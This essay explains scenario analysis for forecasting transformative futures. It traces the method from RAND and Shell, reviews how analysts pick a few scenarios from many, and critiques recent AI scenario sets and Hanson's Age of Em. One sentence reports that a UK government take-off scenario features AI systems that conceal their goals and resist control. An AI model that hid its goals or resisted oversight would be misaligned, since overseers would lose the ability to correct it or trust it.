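# Scenario analysis for forecasting transformative futures, and how much detail it can support

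## What is scenario analysis, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario analysis is a way of studying the future in which an analyst describes a few distinct courses events could take, called scenarios, and works out what would follow from the assumptions behind each. The analyst takes these defining assumptions as given and does not try to predict them. Military planners in the United States developed the method after the Second World War, and companies and governments took it up from the 1960s under the name scenario planning. More recently, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, has recommended it for questions about artificial intelligence.

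People in the field do not agree on a definition. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) traces the history of the method, partly to clear up the confusion, and identifies three main schools of technique. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rah Simple Scenarios*, describes the method as a modest number of internally consistent scenarios, told like stories, that together span the main uncertainties and disagreements. Hanson adds that a scenario should describe an equilibrium, the state a society settles into after a change, and leave out the transition. Many authors ignore that condition, and *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) notes that the word can mean either a future state or the development that leads to one.

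### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose an economist wants to say something about the price of labour twenty-five years from now, when machines may be able to do most of the jobs that people do for pay. (The numbers in this example are only for illustration.)

A point forecast gives a single number for a given date, such as an average hourly wage that is 20% higher than today's after inflation. Anyone can check it when that date arrives. A trend extrapolation produces such a number by assuming that past growth will continue. If wages have grown by 1% a year and keep doing so, they will be 28% higher after twenty-five years. The calculation leaves out the effect of machines, so it is reliable only if whatever made wages grow in the past keeps operating. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each range of outcomes, such as a 60% chance that wages rise, a 25% chance that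 they fall by up to half and a 15% chance that they fall further. This is a more honest statement of uncertainty, but it doesn't show why wages might collapse or what else would be true if they did.

To build a scenario, the economist starts from a premise, such as that a machine can do most jobs as well as a person and costs $5 an hour to run. Employers in those jobs will then pay a person little more than $5 for an hour of the same work, and that ceiling on wages falls as manufacturers learn to build cheaper machines. People move into the jobs that machines cannot do, and the added competition pushes pay there down. Meanwhile, the owners of the machines, now richer, spend part of their gains on services that only people can provide, which pushes pay up. The result depends heavily on how many such jobs remain. If there are few, most wages end up near the running cost of a machine, governments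 that rely on income tax lose revenue, and households depend on what they own or on public transfers. If some human step stays essential to a large part of production, the people who can do it become scarce and their pay rises. These two scenarios each describe a mechanism, though so far without a date or a probability, and they differ in how much work still needs people, which is worth measuring now.

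Companies run similar exercises. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes one at Unum Limited, a British provider of income protection and other employee benefits, whose business depends on how many people have jobs. Its executives had in effect been relying on a forecast that largely extrapolated current trends, with moderate disruption from AI. Ramirez and colleagues call a picture like this, which managers hold without examining it, a "ghost scenario". In early 2025 the firm's strategy team developed three alternatives to it for 2040, varying whether AI mainly displaces jobs or creates new high-skilled ones, and how far the government intervenes, especially in the labour market.

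### Three purposes

Scenarios are usually called predictive if they describe what will probably happen, explorative if they describe what could happen, and normative if they describe what people should bring about. Börjeson and colleagues base these categories on the user's questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how can we reach a given target? They divide each category in two, and FoAM's *scenario methods*, a summary for practitioners, lists the resulting six types.

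Predictive work consists of forecasts and what-ifs, such as how wages will change if the running cost of machines halves. Explorative work can concern outside events, such as the arrival of the machines, or the results of the user's own strategy. For example, a trade union might ask what could happen to its members if it resists automation or bargains over it. In normative work, the author starts with a goal, such as ensuring that no household loses income when machines take over most jobs, and works backwards to the taxes or ownership rules that would achieve it. The goal may be reachable by adjusting present institutions (the preserving type) or only by replacing them (the transforming type).

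One study can mix the types, so a reader may mistake an exploration for a prediction, or a programme for either. Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because so many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the early scenario writers, would have refused to. Here, a scenario forecast means a scenario that its writers offer as their best guess at what will happen, usually with dates. In the Oxford method that Ramirez and colleagues teach, by contrast, a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". Whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all remains in dispute.

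### Why an unlikely premise can still inform

A scenario consists mostly of conditional forecasts, which are claims about what will happen if a stated assumption holds. For example, "If a $5 machine can do this job, the wage for it will fall towards $5." This claim can be sound even if nobody ever builds the machine, though nobody could then check it against real events.

An unlikely scenario may still matter. Suppose the economist gives the machines a 10% chance of arriving within the period, and puts the chance of a collapse in wages at 70% if they arrive and 5% if they do not. The overall chance of a collapse is then 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115, of which 0.07, or about three-fifths, comes from the case in which the machines arrive. A finance ministry that dropped the scenario because it will probably not happen would ignore most of the risk it wanted to study.

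Hanson has a different reason, which concerns the baseline scenario, the reference case that an analyst varies to produce the others. He argues that the baseline should often be the case that is easiest to analyse, even if another is more probable. A major war may well be likely within a century, but starting from a baseline without wars lets the analyst add one between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, and see what each changes. Economists use competitive markets in the same way. Hanson acknowledges that a baseline can be too simple to be useful, as with a future in which an asteroid kills everything. He also admits that his approach is like looking for one's keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. The defence is that analysts need a case they can understand as a starting point for exploring harder ones, which seems fair as long as they do go on to explore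 them.

A premise can even be useful because it is implausible. The best-known example is in Wack (1985), *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. Pierre Wack directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, when many of its managers assumed that oil supply would keep expanding to meet demand. In 1972 his team wrote down what that would require and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. First, explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff gave each province individually a 30% chance. Second, exporting countries would have to keep depleting their oil for money they could not usefully spend. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Wack reports that managers realized how large the coming change would be when they saw how improbable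 this scenario was.

### RAND, Shell and the French school

Most accounts, among them SRI's *Scenario planning*, trace the method to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military. Kahn used scenarios to think through thermonuclear war, which he notoriously held to be survivable. According to the historian Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, he left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations, with Shell as an early client. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which also contains specific forecasts that others could later score. Businesses were receptive, according to Fosbrook (2017) in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, because by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners believed that their forecasts merely extended recent figures and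 that companies had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come.

Gaston Berger was developing similar methods in France at the same time, at his Centre d'Etudes Prospectives. The encyclopaedia article *Scenario planning* describes his approach, *La Prospective*, as normative, with scenarios meant to guide public policy. Michel Godet continued this approach from the mid-1970s with scenarios for companies and public institutions.

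Wack began working with scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. Shell's planning system then looked six years ahead and, in his judgement, assumed more of the same. His first attempt combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French regulation of oil, into four cases. At headquarters in 1971, his group produced four more: a surprise-free case, a tripling of the tax that producer governments took on oil, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. These were consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could not use them. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties helps little, and that an analyst has to separate what is uncertain from what is predetermined. He called events predetermined if they have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but their consequences have yet to unfold. For example, once heavy monsoon rain falls on the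 upper Ganges, a flood is predetermined and will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

Wack's team applied the distinction to oil by examining the exporting countries one by one. They found that none had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the revenue, so none had a strong motive to pump as much as the importers were counting on. In the labour example, most of the people who will be looking for work in twenty years are already alive, while the cost of the machines is uncertain. Burt and Wright remark in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that Wack's idea has received little attention since, which is odd given how much of his argument depends on it.

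### What the Shell record shows about 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and over the following winter the world oil price quadrupled (Resources, *Twenty years after the energy crisis*). The founding story of corporate scenario planning is that Shell had foreseen this. In its anniversary book, Shell (2013) calls the episode "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success", and Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) still write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that one of the scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices.

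Shell's scenario books are less flattering. Michael Jefferson, who joined the company as chief economist in January 1974, reviews them in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He warns that his account is a personal recollection, but he cites the books by page.

| Date | What Shell's planners wrote or did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Probabilistic study with no oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 | Jefferson |
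| September 1972 | Presentation to top management; one family of scenarios has a supply disruption in 1975 | Wack |
| January 1973 | Scenario book; oil reaches $6.15 in the highest case; a break in price and supply comes before 1980 in three scenarios | Jefferson |
| May 1973 | Report on a single scenario of danger to the industrial economies, which its authors call "an extreme assumption" | Jefferson |
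| October 1973 | Visits to governments of oil-consuming countries; the embargo begins later that month | Turnbull |
| October 1974 | Scenario book that introduces "the Rapids", the team's name for the turbulent years ahead | Jefferson |

The planners expected a break when a price agreement in Tehran was renegotiated, but it came two years earlier, with a war. Jefferson had privately guessed a price of $10 to $12 and found the actual rise in line with that. By that measure, the highest figure in the January 1973 book was little more than half the actual price. The tripling that Wack describes in a 1971 scenario is of the producers' tax take, not the price. The team was right about the mechanism, a tight market in which exporters had good reasons to hold back. The magazine's introduction to Wack's article claims only that Shell was prepared for "the eventuality—if not the timing".

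It is harder to say how much credit the method deserves. The historian Jenny Andersson notes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that a BP study had also foreseen a supply constraint, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments. Even within Shell, by Wack's own count, no more than a third of the critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months that followed. Fosbrook doubts that anyone can connect the scenarios directly to better strategy or profits, and cites former Shell planners who consider it an urban legend that Shell foresaw the oil crisis. Two of those planners, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the Shell method was never really about predicting the future. Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers, replies that the scenarios did influence the company.

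Jefferson relates that Shell's early scenario work, in which high oil prices made room for coal and nuclear power, led the company to make an expensive investment in 1973, buying half of the reactor builder Gulf General Atomics. Shell's planners were roughly right about oil but wrong about what would replace it, and the company had left the venture by 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not make money at realistic prices.

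### Transformative futures and the cost of detail

A transformative future is one in which some change alters society about as much as farming or industry did. Even skilled forecasters handle such futures badly, because they normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Convergence Analysis finds no clear set of similar cases for many questions about advanced AI. Farming and industry are only two cases, which is too few to estimate a frequency reliably.

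Trends are the other standard resource, but they may break. Wack conceded that forecasts that assume tomorrow will resemble today are often right, but they fail at major shifts, when planners need them most. In the summer of 1981, five prominent forecasters had a median forecast of 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. They missed an ordinary recession only one year ahead. The long record of wage growth comes from a period when people still had to run the machines, so it contains no direct evidence about a period when they do not.

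None of this makes scenarios accurate. Convergence Analysis recommends them as a complement to forecasting, partly to identify which questions are worth forecasting. Hanson likes the method but thinks it is popular partly because insiders can usually use it to support whatever conclusion they want. Detail protects against that. In their January 1973 book, Shell's planners aimed for enough detail to let the company work out strategies. They were right to, because a refinery manager can do much more with a price, a volume and a year than with the news that oil will become more expensive. Detail also lets others score the work afterwards. We can tell how far off Shell's planners were because they printed a figure of $6.15.

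But each added claim is another that could be false. The joint probability of a set of claims, the chance that all of them are true, can't be higher than that of the least likely one. "Wages will fall" could come true in many ways. "Wages will fall to the running cost of a machine by 2045, first in office work, and governments will respond with a basic income" gives a ministry far more to prepare for but is much less likely to be entirely right. Detail also makes scenarios harder to produce and understand. Wack found in France that his team's workload would nearly quadruple if each of four scenarios were as detailed as a normal plan. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), describes a futurist's six scenarios, which Wack thought were beautifully written but impenetrable to the managers who would have to hear them.

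Authors can ease the problem by marking which details they assert as likely, given the scenario, and which they include only to make it concrete. Readers can then ignore a wrong street name in a story about 2045 but count a wrong wage heavily against it. Authors have to mark the details in advance, because if they wait until the outcome is known, they can claim that every wrong detail was only illustrative, and nobody can test the scenario.

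## How are a few scenarios chosen from all possible futures?

Most sets of AI scenarios that governments and research groups have published recently contain four or five scenarios. But if an analyst lets ten uncertain features of the world, called parameters, differ between scenarios, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations. The analyst therefore discards nearly all of them, and the main procedures for choosing scenarios differ in how openly the analyst does so.

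### Crossing two driving forces

In the most familiar procedure, the analyst lists the forces that might shape the outcome, picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain, chooses two extremes for each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. In the labour example, the economist might pick the running cost of the machines and the number of jobs machines cannot do.

| | Few jobs still need people | Many jobs still need people |
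|---|---|---|
| **Machines cost $5 an hour** | Most wages fall towards $5 | People move into the remaining jobs, and spending by the machines' owners supports their pay |
| **Machines cost $50 an hour** | Employers could replace most workers, but keep those who cost less than $50 | Work changes little |

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) likewise draws four futures from two themes, advances in AI and trends in talent.

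A manager can remember four stories, and the grid makes their differences obvious. But the grid works well only if the two forces are independent. Here they probably aren't, because the engineering that makes machines cheap also tends to widen the range of jobs they can do. The top-left and bottom-right cells then hold most of the probability, and the other two get full stories only because the method fills every cell. The analyst also has to decide everything else while writing, such as who owns the machines and what the government does, and readers never see the alternatives. Wack's first scenarios in France came from a grid of this kind, and he concluded that crossing obvious uncertainties achieves little.

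A grid can have more than four cells. Convergence Analysis takes three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) from the economist Anton Korinek: about five years, about twenty, and "business as usual". It combines these with three levels of difficulty that the AI company Anthropic uses for technical safety, giving nine scenarios. The parameters need to be examined together because which timeline is better can depend on how hard safety is. If safety turns out to be easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and five years could then be better than twenty, even though twenty may look better when timelines are considered alone.

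An analyst who considers each parameter alone will miss effects that arise from combinations of parameters. Hua and Belfield considered each parameter alone in a study of how well the EU could enforce competition law under different AI developments. They had four parameters with three values and one with six, which gave 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations, too many to go through by hand. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for reasoning through every combination at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has.

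### Striking out pairs that do not fit

Morphological analysis can overcome that limit. The analyst lists the parameters and the possible values of each, compares the values two at a time, and marks the pairs that cannot occur together. The analyst then discards every combination that contains a marked pair.

Suppose the economist now uses four parameters with three values each:

- the running cost of a machine ($5, $15 or $50 an hour)
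- the share of paid work that machines do (little, half or most)
- who owns the machines (a few firms, many firms or the state)
- what displaced workers receive (nothing, temporary benefits or a permanent income)

These give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The economist first rules out machines that cost $50 an hour and do most of the work, since people would be cheaper for much of it. That pair can occur with any of the three owners and any of the three kinds of support, so excluding it removes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations and leaves 72. The economist then rules out state ownership with no support for displaced workers. This pair also occurs in nine combinations, but one of them also contains the first pair and was already removed, so the second exclusion removes eight more and leaves 64.

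Checking pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves much more work in a bigger table. Ten parameters with five values each contain 45 pairs of parameters and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. At a minute per pair, an analyst could judge them all in under nineteen hours, whereas judging all 9,765,625 combinations at the same speed would take more than eighteen years without a break. Each forbidden pair rules out 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, or 4% of the total. However, checking pairs misses any conflict that arises only when three values are combined.

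The table also doesn't show why two outcomes are marked as unable to occur together. Expensive machines doing most of the work would require employers to ignore their costs. But a government could own every machine and pay people nothing, so an economist who rules this out is judging only that it seems unlikely.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office first built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original set had five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) with two extremes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Morphological analysis reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition makes labour displacement a separate parameter, which raises the number of extreme combinations to 64. The office also added a scenario with new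 themes, called Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities better, which is a reasonable aim but unrelated to consistency or likelihood.

### A published filter, checked

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has described its procedure for choosing scenarios in enough detail for others to check. Its team started with 25 parameters and looked for those most independent of one another. They dropped "upstream" parameters such as public backlash, which would act mainly by slowing AI development or making a treaty more likely. They also dropped "downstream" ones such as job loss, which would follow largely from how autonomous AI systems become. Nine yes-or-no parameters remained. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which the Centre calls automated AI research, and another is whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.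 Since 25 yes-or-no parameters allow 33,554,432 combinations and nine allow 512, this step removed far more combinations than any later step.

The team then looked at pairs and triplets, and lists four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Combinations it removes alone |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no method for aligning AI systems that people can no longer check | Alignment matters less if AI stays weaker | 128 |
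| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no treaty | The two leads conflict unless countries coordinate | 64 |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse | Cases with misuse matter more for policy | 128 |
| An escalating race between the United States and China, without automated AI research | AI would not become such a high security priority | 128 |

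The exclusions overlap, and they leave five of the eight combinations of research, alignment and rivalry, seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, American lead and treaty, and three of the four combinations of downloadable models and guardrails. The ninth parameter, whether AI agents are economically useful, can take either value, so 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations remain. The team then relied mostly on personal judgement to reduce these to about ten narratives, grouping similar combinations and deciding which were "must-have".

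The filter also has some odd effects. Taken literally, the first exclusion removes worlds with neither automated AI research nor a reliable method of alignment, which roughly describes the world in April 2025, when the Centre finished its work. The only slow-progress worlds it keeps are those in which somebody has solved alignment. Presumably the Centre meant to stop varying alignment in slow-progress worlds. The second exclusion removes worlds with a Chinese front-runner unless there is a treaty. If a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead of everyone, there would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer would also count as "less than 1 year ahead" of the leading Chinese one. For the third exclusion, the Centre prints the value for inadequate guardrails, although its explanation requires adequate ones. This is probably a slip, and the total is 210 either way. Few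 groups publish a table like the Centre's, and we could not have found these problems without it.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents a simpler scheme with two main variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Its five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Some endings came from reviewers. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested a long standoff instead, and the team kept both.

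In Plateau, the endings depend on the result of one very large training run in 2027. In "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors retreat and AI settles into everyday use. In "Decentralised mayhem", it succeeds, another company releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research group breaks the safeguards. In "A bright winter", open models are widely available and the worst misuse never happens, which is close to the combination that the Centre had excluded as less relevant. Many of those models are older or smaller, though, so they may fall below the Centre's threshold for "powerful". The Centre seems to have improved on its own filter when it had to write a full story.

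### Choosing by expert opinion

Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues started with a much larger table. It has 14 parameters, including the speed of the transition, the leading region and the state of international governance. The parameters have 47 possible values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked experts for forecasts on each parameter, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. They named these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

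This avoids relying on one team's sense of what goes together. But as Convergence Analysis points out, the resulting clusters describe expert forecasts, and predict events only as well as those forecasts do. The same article cites a large survey of AI experts whose answers differed widely and shifted with the wording of the questions. Clustering also leaves out futures that hardly any expert expects, and those may be the futures for which planners most need scenarios.

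### Scoring how outcomes affect one another

Morphological analysis either allows or forbids each pair of states, but many influences only make an outcome somewhat easier or harder. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, scores these influences. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts list the variables and their possible states, then rate how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other. The scores are not probabilities, and they can come from published research, experts or the analysts' own estimates.

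In a small example, the economist uses three variables with two states each and scores from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

| | Cheap machines | Dear machines | Few human jobs | Many human jobs | Basic income | No basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap machines** | – | – | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dear machines** | – | – | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
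| **Few human jobs** | +2 | −2 | – | – | +3 | −3 |
| **Many human jobs** | −2 | +2 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Basic income** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **No basic income** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The scores are based on the reasoning that cheap machines encourage firms to reorganise work around them, a large market makes machines cheaper to build, job losses create demand for a basic income, and the tax on machines that pays for it raises their running cost.

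The economist tests a combination by adding up the scores in its three rows. In the combination of cheap machines, few human jobs and no basic income, cheap machines score 2 + 1 = +3, against −3 for expensive ones, and few human jobs score +2, against −2 for many. But no basic income scores −3, against +3 for a basic income, so the combination is unstable. With a basic income instead, cheap machines score 2 − 1 = +1, few human jobs +2 and basic income +3. Each state now scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is stable. The only other stable combination among the eight possible ones is expensive machines, many human jobs and no basic income.

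The method finds two scenarios without anyone picking them, but the scores are still matters of judgement. If the economist thinks that the tax raises running costs a lot, and changes the 1s in the "Basic income" row to 3s, cheap machines score 2 − 3 = −1 in the first scenario. That scenario is then no longer stable, which leaves only the one in which little changes. An analyst should therefore vary the doubtful scores and report which scenarios remain stable.

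The method also takes more work than striking out pairs, because influence has to be scored in both directions. Ten variables with five states each need 2,250 scores instead of 1,125 judgements. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, recommends it for topics that are too complex to work through mentally and are understood only qualitatively. Most questions about transformative futures fit that description. Because the method selects stable combinations, it suits Hanson's equilibrium scenarios better than it suits describing the disruption that leads to them.

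### What disappears when a range becomes a few cases

Many parameters, such as the speed of AI progress, have no natural categories. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, divides that speed into four cases. One of its measures is the length of the longest software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The
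paper starts from a length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

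(A day here is 24 hours of work, so 24 days is nearly 580 hours.)

The four cases leave wide gaps between them. Suppose a rule on AI contractors works as long as systems can finish five-day tasks but fails once they can finish ten-day ones. A regulator who tests the rule against the scenarios learns only that it fails somewhere between two-day and 24-day tasks. On the Progress Continues path, AI takes about two years to cross that gap, and the regulator cannot tell when in those two years the rule will fail. Yes-or-no parameters are even cruder. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner with a lead of thirteen months but not eleven, and treats thirteen months the same as five years.

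The boundaries can also determine the result. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and calculate the effect of changing it. At 30% the accelerated scenario arrives in 2027, at 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. The rate matters so much because it limits the total time that all the doublings can take. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + …, which stays below 70 months however many doublings there are. The curve therefore becomes vertical in under six years. With 3% the limit is about 233 months, or more than nineteen years.

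Cases defined by a steady rate of progress also leave out changes in pace. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would fit none of the four cases.

Finally, events can fall outside the range of the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, using information up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which put the longest task AI could complete at about 12 hours as of that February. This is already three times the 2030 figure for Progress Stalls. Even the accelerating path takes more than a year to get from 137 minutes to 12 hours, so within a few months the measurement was ahead of all four scenarios, although they were meant to range from a plateau to superhuman AI. Task length is the only curve they plot, but it covers structured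 software tasks at partial reliability, and Hobbs and colleagues describe their projections as illustrative. They rely more on a broader set of abilities, on which AI may have moved less.

An analyst can avoid cutting the range by having a computer run thousands of cases, but then nobody can read them all as stories.

### Simple baselines

In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, Hanson prefers a simple baseline to the most probable one, though he grants that a most-probable baseline is convenient in that its variations may be about equally likely. He also doesn't want everything in the baseline to be simple. Some features belong there because the forecast is about them, some because they are far more likely than the alternatives, and others because they make the consequences easier to work out.

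Hobbs and colleagues build their scenarios in much this way. They rate AI on nine abilities, such as language, memory and physical manipulation, with five levels each, which allows 5⁹ = 1,953,125 profiles. Their four main scenarios assume that each ability keeps improving at roughly its present rate relative to the others. This is unlikely to hold exactly, but it gives them a baseline for eight variants. "Forgetful AI", for example, is the Progress Continues scenario with memory one level lower. Social interaction and problem solving also drop a level, because both depend on memory. Nearly everything else stays the same, so a reader can follow the effect of weak memory.

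The Government Office for Science leaves new British government policy out of all five of its scenarios. The government is unlikely to do nothing about AI until 2030, but the omission lets a department add its own policy and see what changes. But readers may forget this condition. The office's warning of serious and possibly existential harms "without government intervention" describes what follows from its baseline, and would read as a forecast if a headline left out those three words.

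### Gaps, and a case for everything else

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that he had defended simplification, which all sciences do, when the real problem is reasoning from an incomplete list of alternatives. Such a list leaves out "black swans", rare and important events that nobody thought to include. Even a perfect analysis of four scenarios gives no protection if a fifth happens. Another commenter suspected that futures are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve would suggest, in which case the missing scenarios could matter more than the listed ones. Hanson's argument does not really address this problem, because a simple baseline helps people work out variations they have already thought of but doesn't help them think of the missing ones.

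The usual remedy is to add a case for "everything else". This makes the list logically complete and requires planners to state how much they trust the other cases. Suppose a ministry gives four scenarios probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then decides that there is a 20% chance of something else. The four probabilities fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. A plan that works in all four scenarios, which the ministry would previously have called safe, now has an 80% chance of facing conditions it has been tested against.

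But this case has no defining assumptions, so the ministry can't use it to estimate wages or tax revenue. It can prepare only in general ways, such as by keeping money in reserve or choosing reversible policies. The case is more useful as a warning, since events that fit none of the named scenarios show that the list needs revising.

In a morphological table, the analyst can add "other" as a value for each parameter. The labour table then has 4⁴ = 256 combinations, of which only the original 81 contain no "other". With ten parameters of five named values each, only 16% of combinations contain no "other". The named values therefore cover a small share of the combinations in a large table, though these counts don't measure probability. Adding "other" also does not account for a parameter that is missing from the table.

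None of the three policy sets includes such a case. Hobbs and colleagues say that their scenarios are not exhaustive, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios.

### What the AI sets vary, and what they share

| Set | What varies | Scenarios | What stays fixed or drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no parameters, shown to readers mainly as speed and concentration | Five, with two endings each | Open models without large-scale misuse; a race without automated AI research |
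| Hobbs and colleagues | The speed of AI progress | Four, with eight variants | Relative progress across abilities, except in the variants; effects on society |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Five | New British policy |
| Kilian and colleagues | Fourteen parameters, from technical design to governance | Four | Links between parameters, which come from expert forecasts |

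The policy sets disagree on how slow AI progress could be. For Hobbs and colleagues, AI in 2030 might be about as capable as in 2025, but in the slowest scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, published four months later, it is still substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. A ministry that uses only the UK set won't test its plans against a complete halt in progress. In all three sets, AI keeps at least its current abilities.

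The scenario sets also tend to assume that AI capability and adoption rise or fall together. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it concedes that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario likewise pairs weak progress with slow adoption. Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, but do not develop this into a variant. The sets are therefore little help in thinking through a future where AI is very capable but hospitals, courts and most employers hardly use it. This omission is serious for the labour economist, because wages depend on the work that machines actually do.

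The British set similarly ties very fast progress to unsafe AI. It has two scenarios for slow progress, two for continued progress, and one for take-off, in which AI systems conceal their goals and resist control. A department that wants to know how very fast progress with safe systems would affect jobs has to write its own scenario.

Events outside AI mostly appear in the scenarios as things that speed it up or slow it down. The Centre for Future Generations classed a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan as upstream parameters and left them out of the nine it used, although one of its endings includes an invasion of Taiwan. This approach is sensible in a study of AI, but less so if people take the scenarios as pictures of the whole world in 2030. The Government Office for Science wants departments across government to use its five scenarios as a shared baseline. If they do,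 any future missing from those scenarios could also be missing from every department's plans.

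## Can a whole society be deduced from one assumption?

The AI scenario sets spend a few pages on each future, while *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) devotes a whole book to one. Hanson assumes a single new technology, the brain emulation or "em", and tries to work out the society that would form around it, including its wages, cities, laws, friendships and swear words. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and simulate how its cells pass signals to one another. If the simulation is good enough, the em thinks and talks like that person. But it can run faster or slower than a human brain, and anyone with the file and a spare computer can copy it. Hanson thinks ems could arrive within about a century.

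In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compares building ems to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who makes the new machine imitate the old one can run the software without understanding how it works. In the same way, engineers could build ems without understanding thought.

### The other assumptions

Hanson needs more than the one technology. He also assumes that:

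- ems are hard to modify, so people can copy them, pause them, change their speed and make a limited range of small "tweaks", but cannot redesign them
- markets are competitive and lightly regulated
- other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive
- habits that nobody fully understands will continue in some form, so that ems, for example, will probably swear because people do

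Hanson then applies results that specialists already accept. He uses physics to work out how to cool an em city, urban economics to estimate its size, and research on productivity to guess what its workers are like. He deliberately keeps to basic results because he thinks an author who applied private theories to so many subjects would lose touch with reality. The details also have to be consistent with one another. For example, a one-hour flight would seem to last about forty days to an em running a thousand times faster than a person, so he expects little long-distance travel.

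Hanson likens the work to economic history, in which scholars describe a whole society from partial evidence and use theory to fill the gaps. Unlike historians, who have some documents to test the theory against, he has only his assumptions.

Hanson follows his own rule of describing the equilibrium and leaving out the transition, because he expects the equilibrium to be easier to understand. George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, his proposal for a later project, adds a reason specific to ems: the transition would be sudden, and so hard to forecast, because an emulation is worth very little until it is complete and working.

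Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by ordinary clocks. A typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience one or two thousand years in that time, which is long enough for customs and laws to settle, but factories and humans would stay on ordinary time. Hanson told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the em revolution could happen within five years once it begins. Even if it is that fast, the transition he leaves out may last longer than the society he describes, and people alive at the time would have to get through it.

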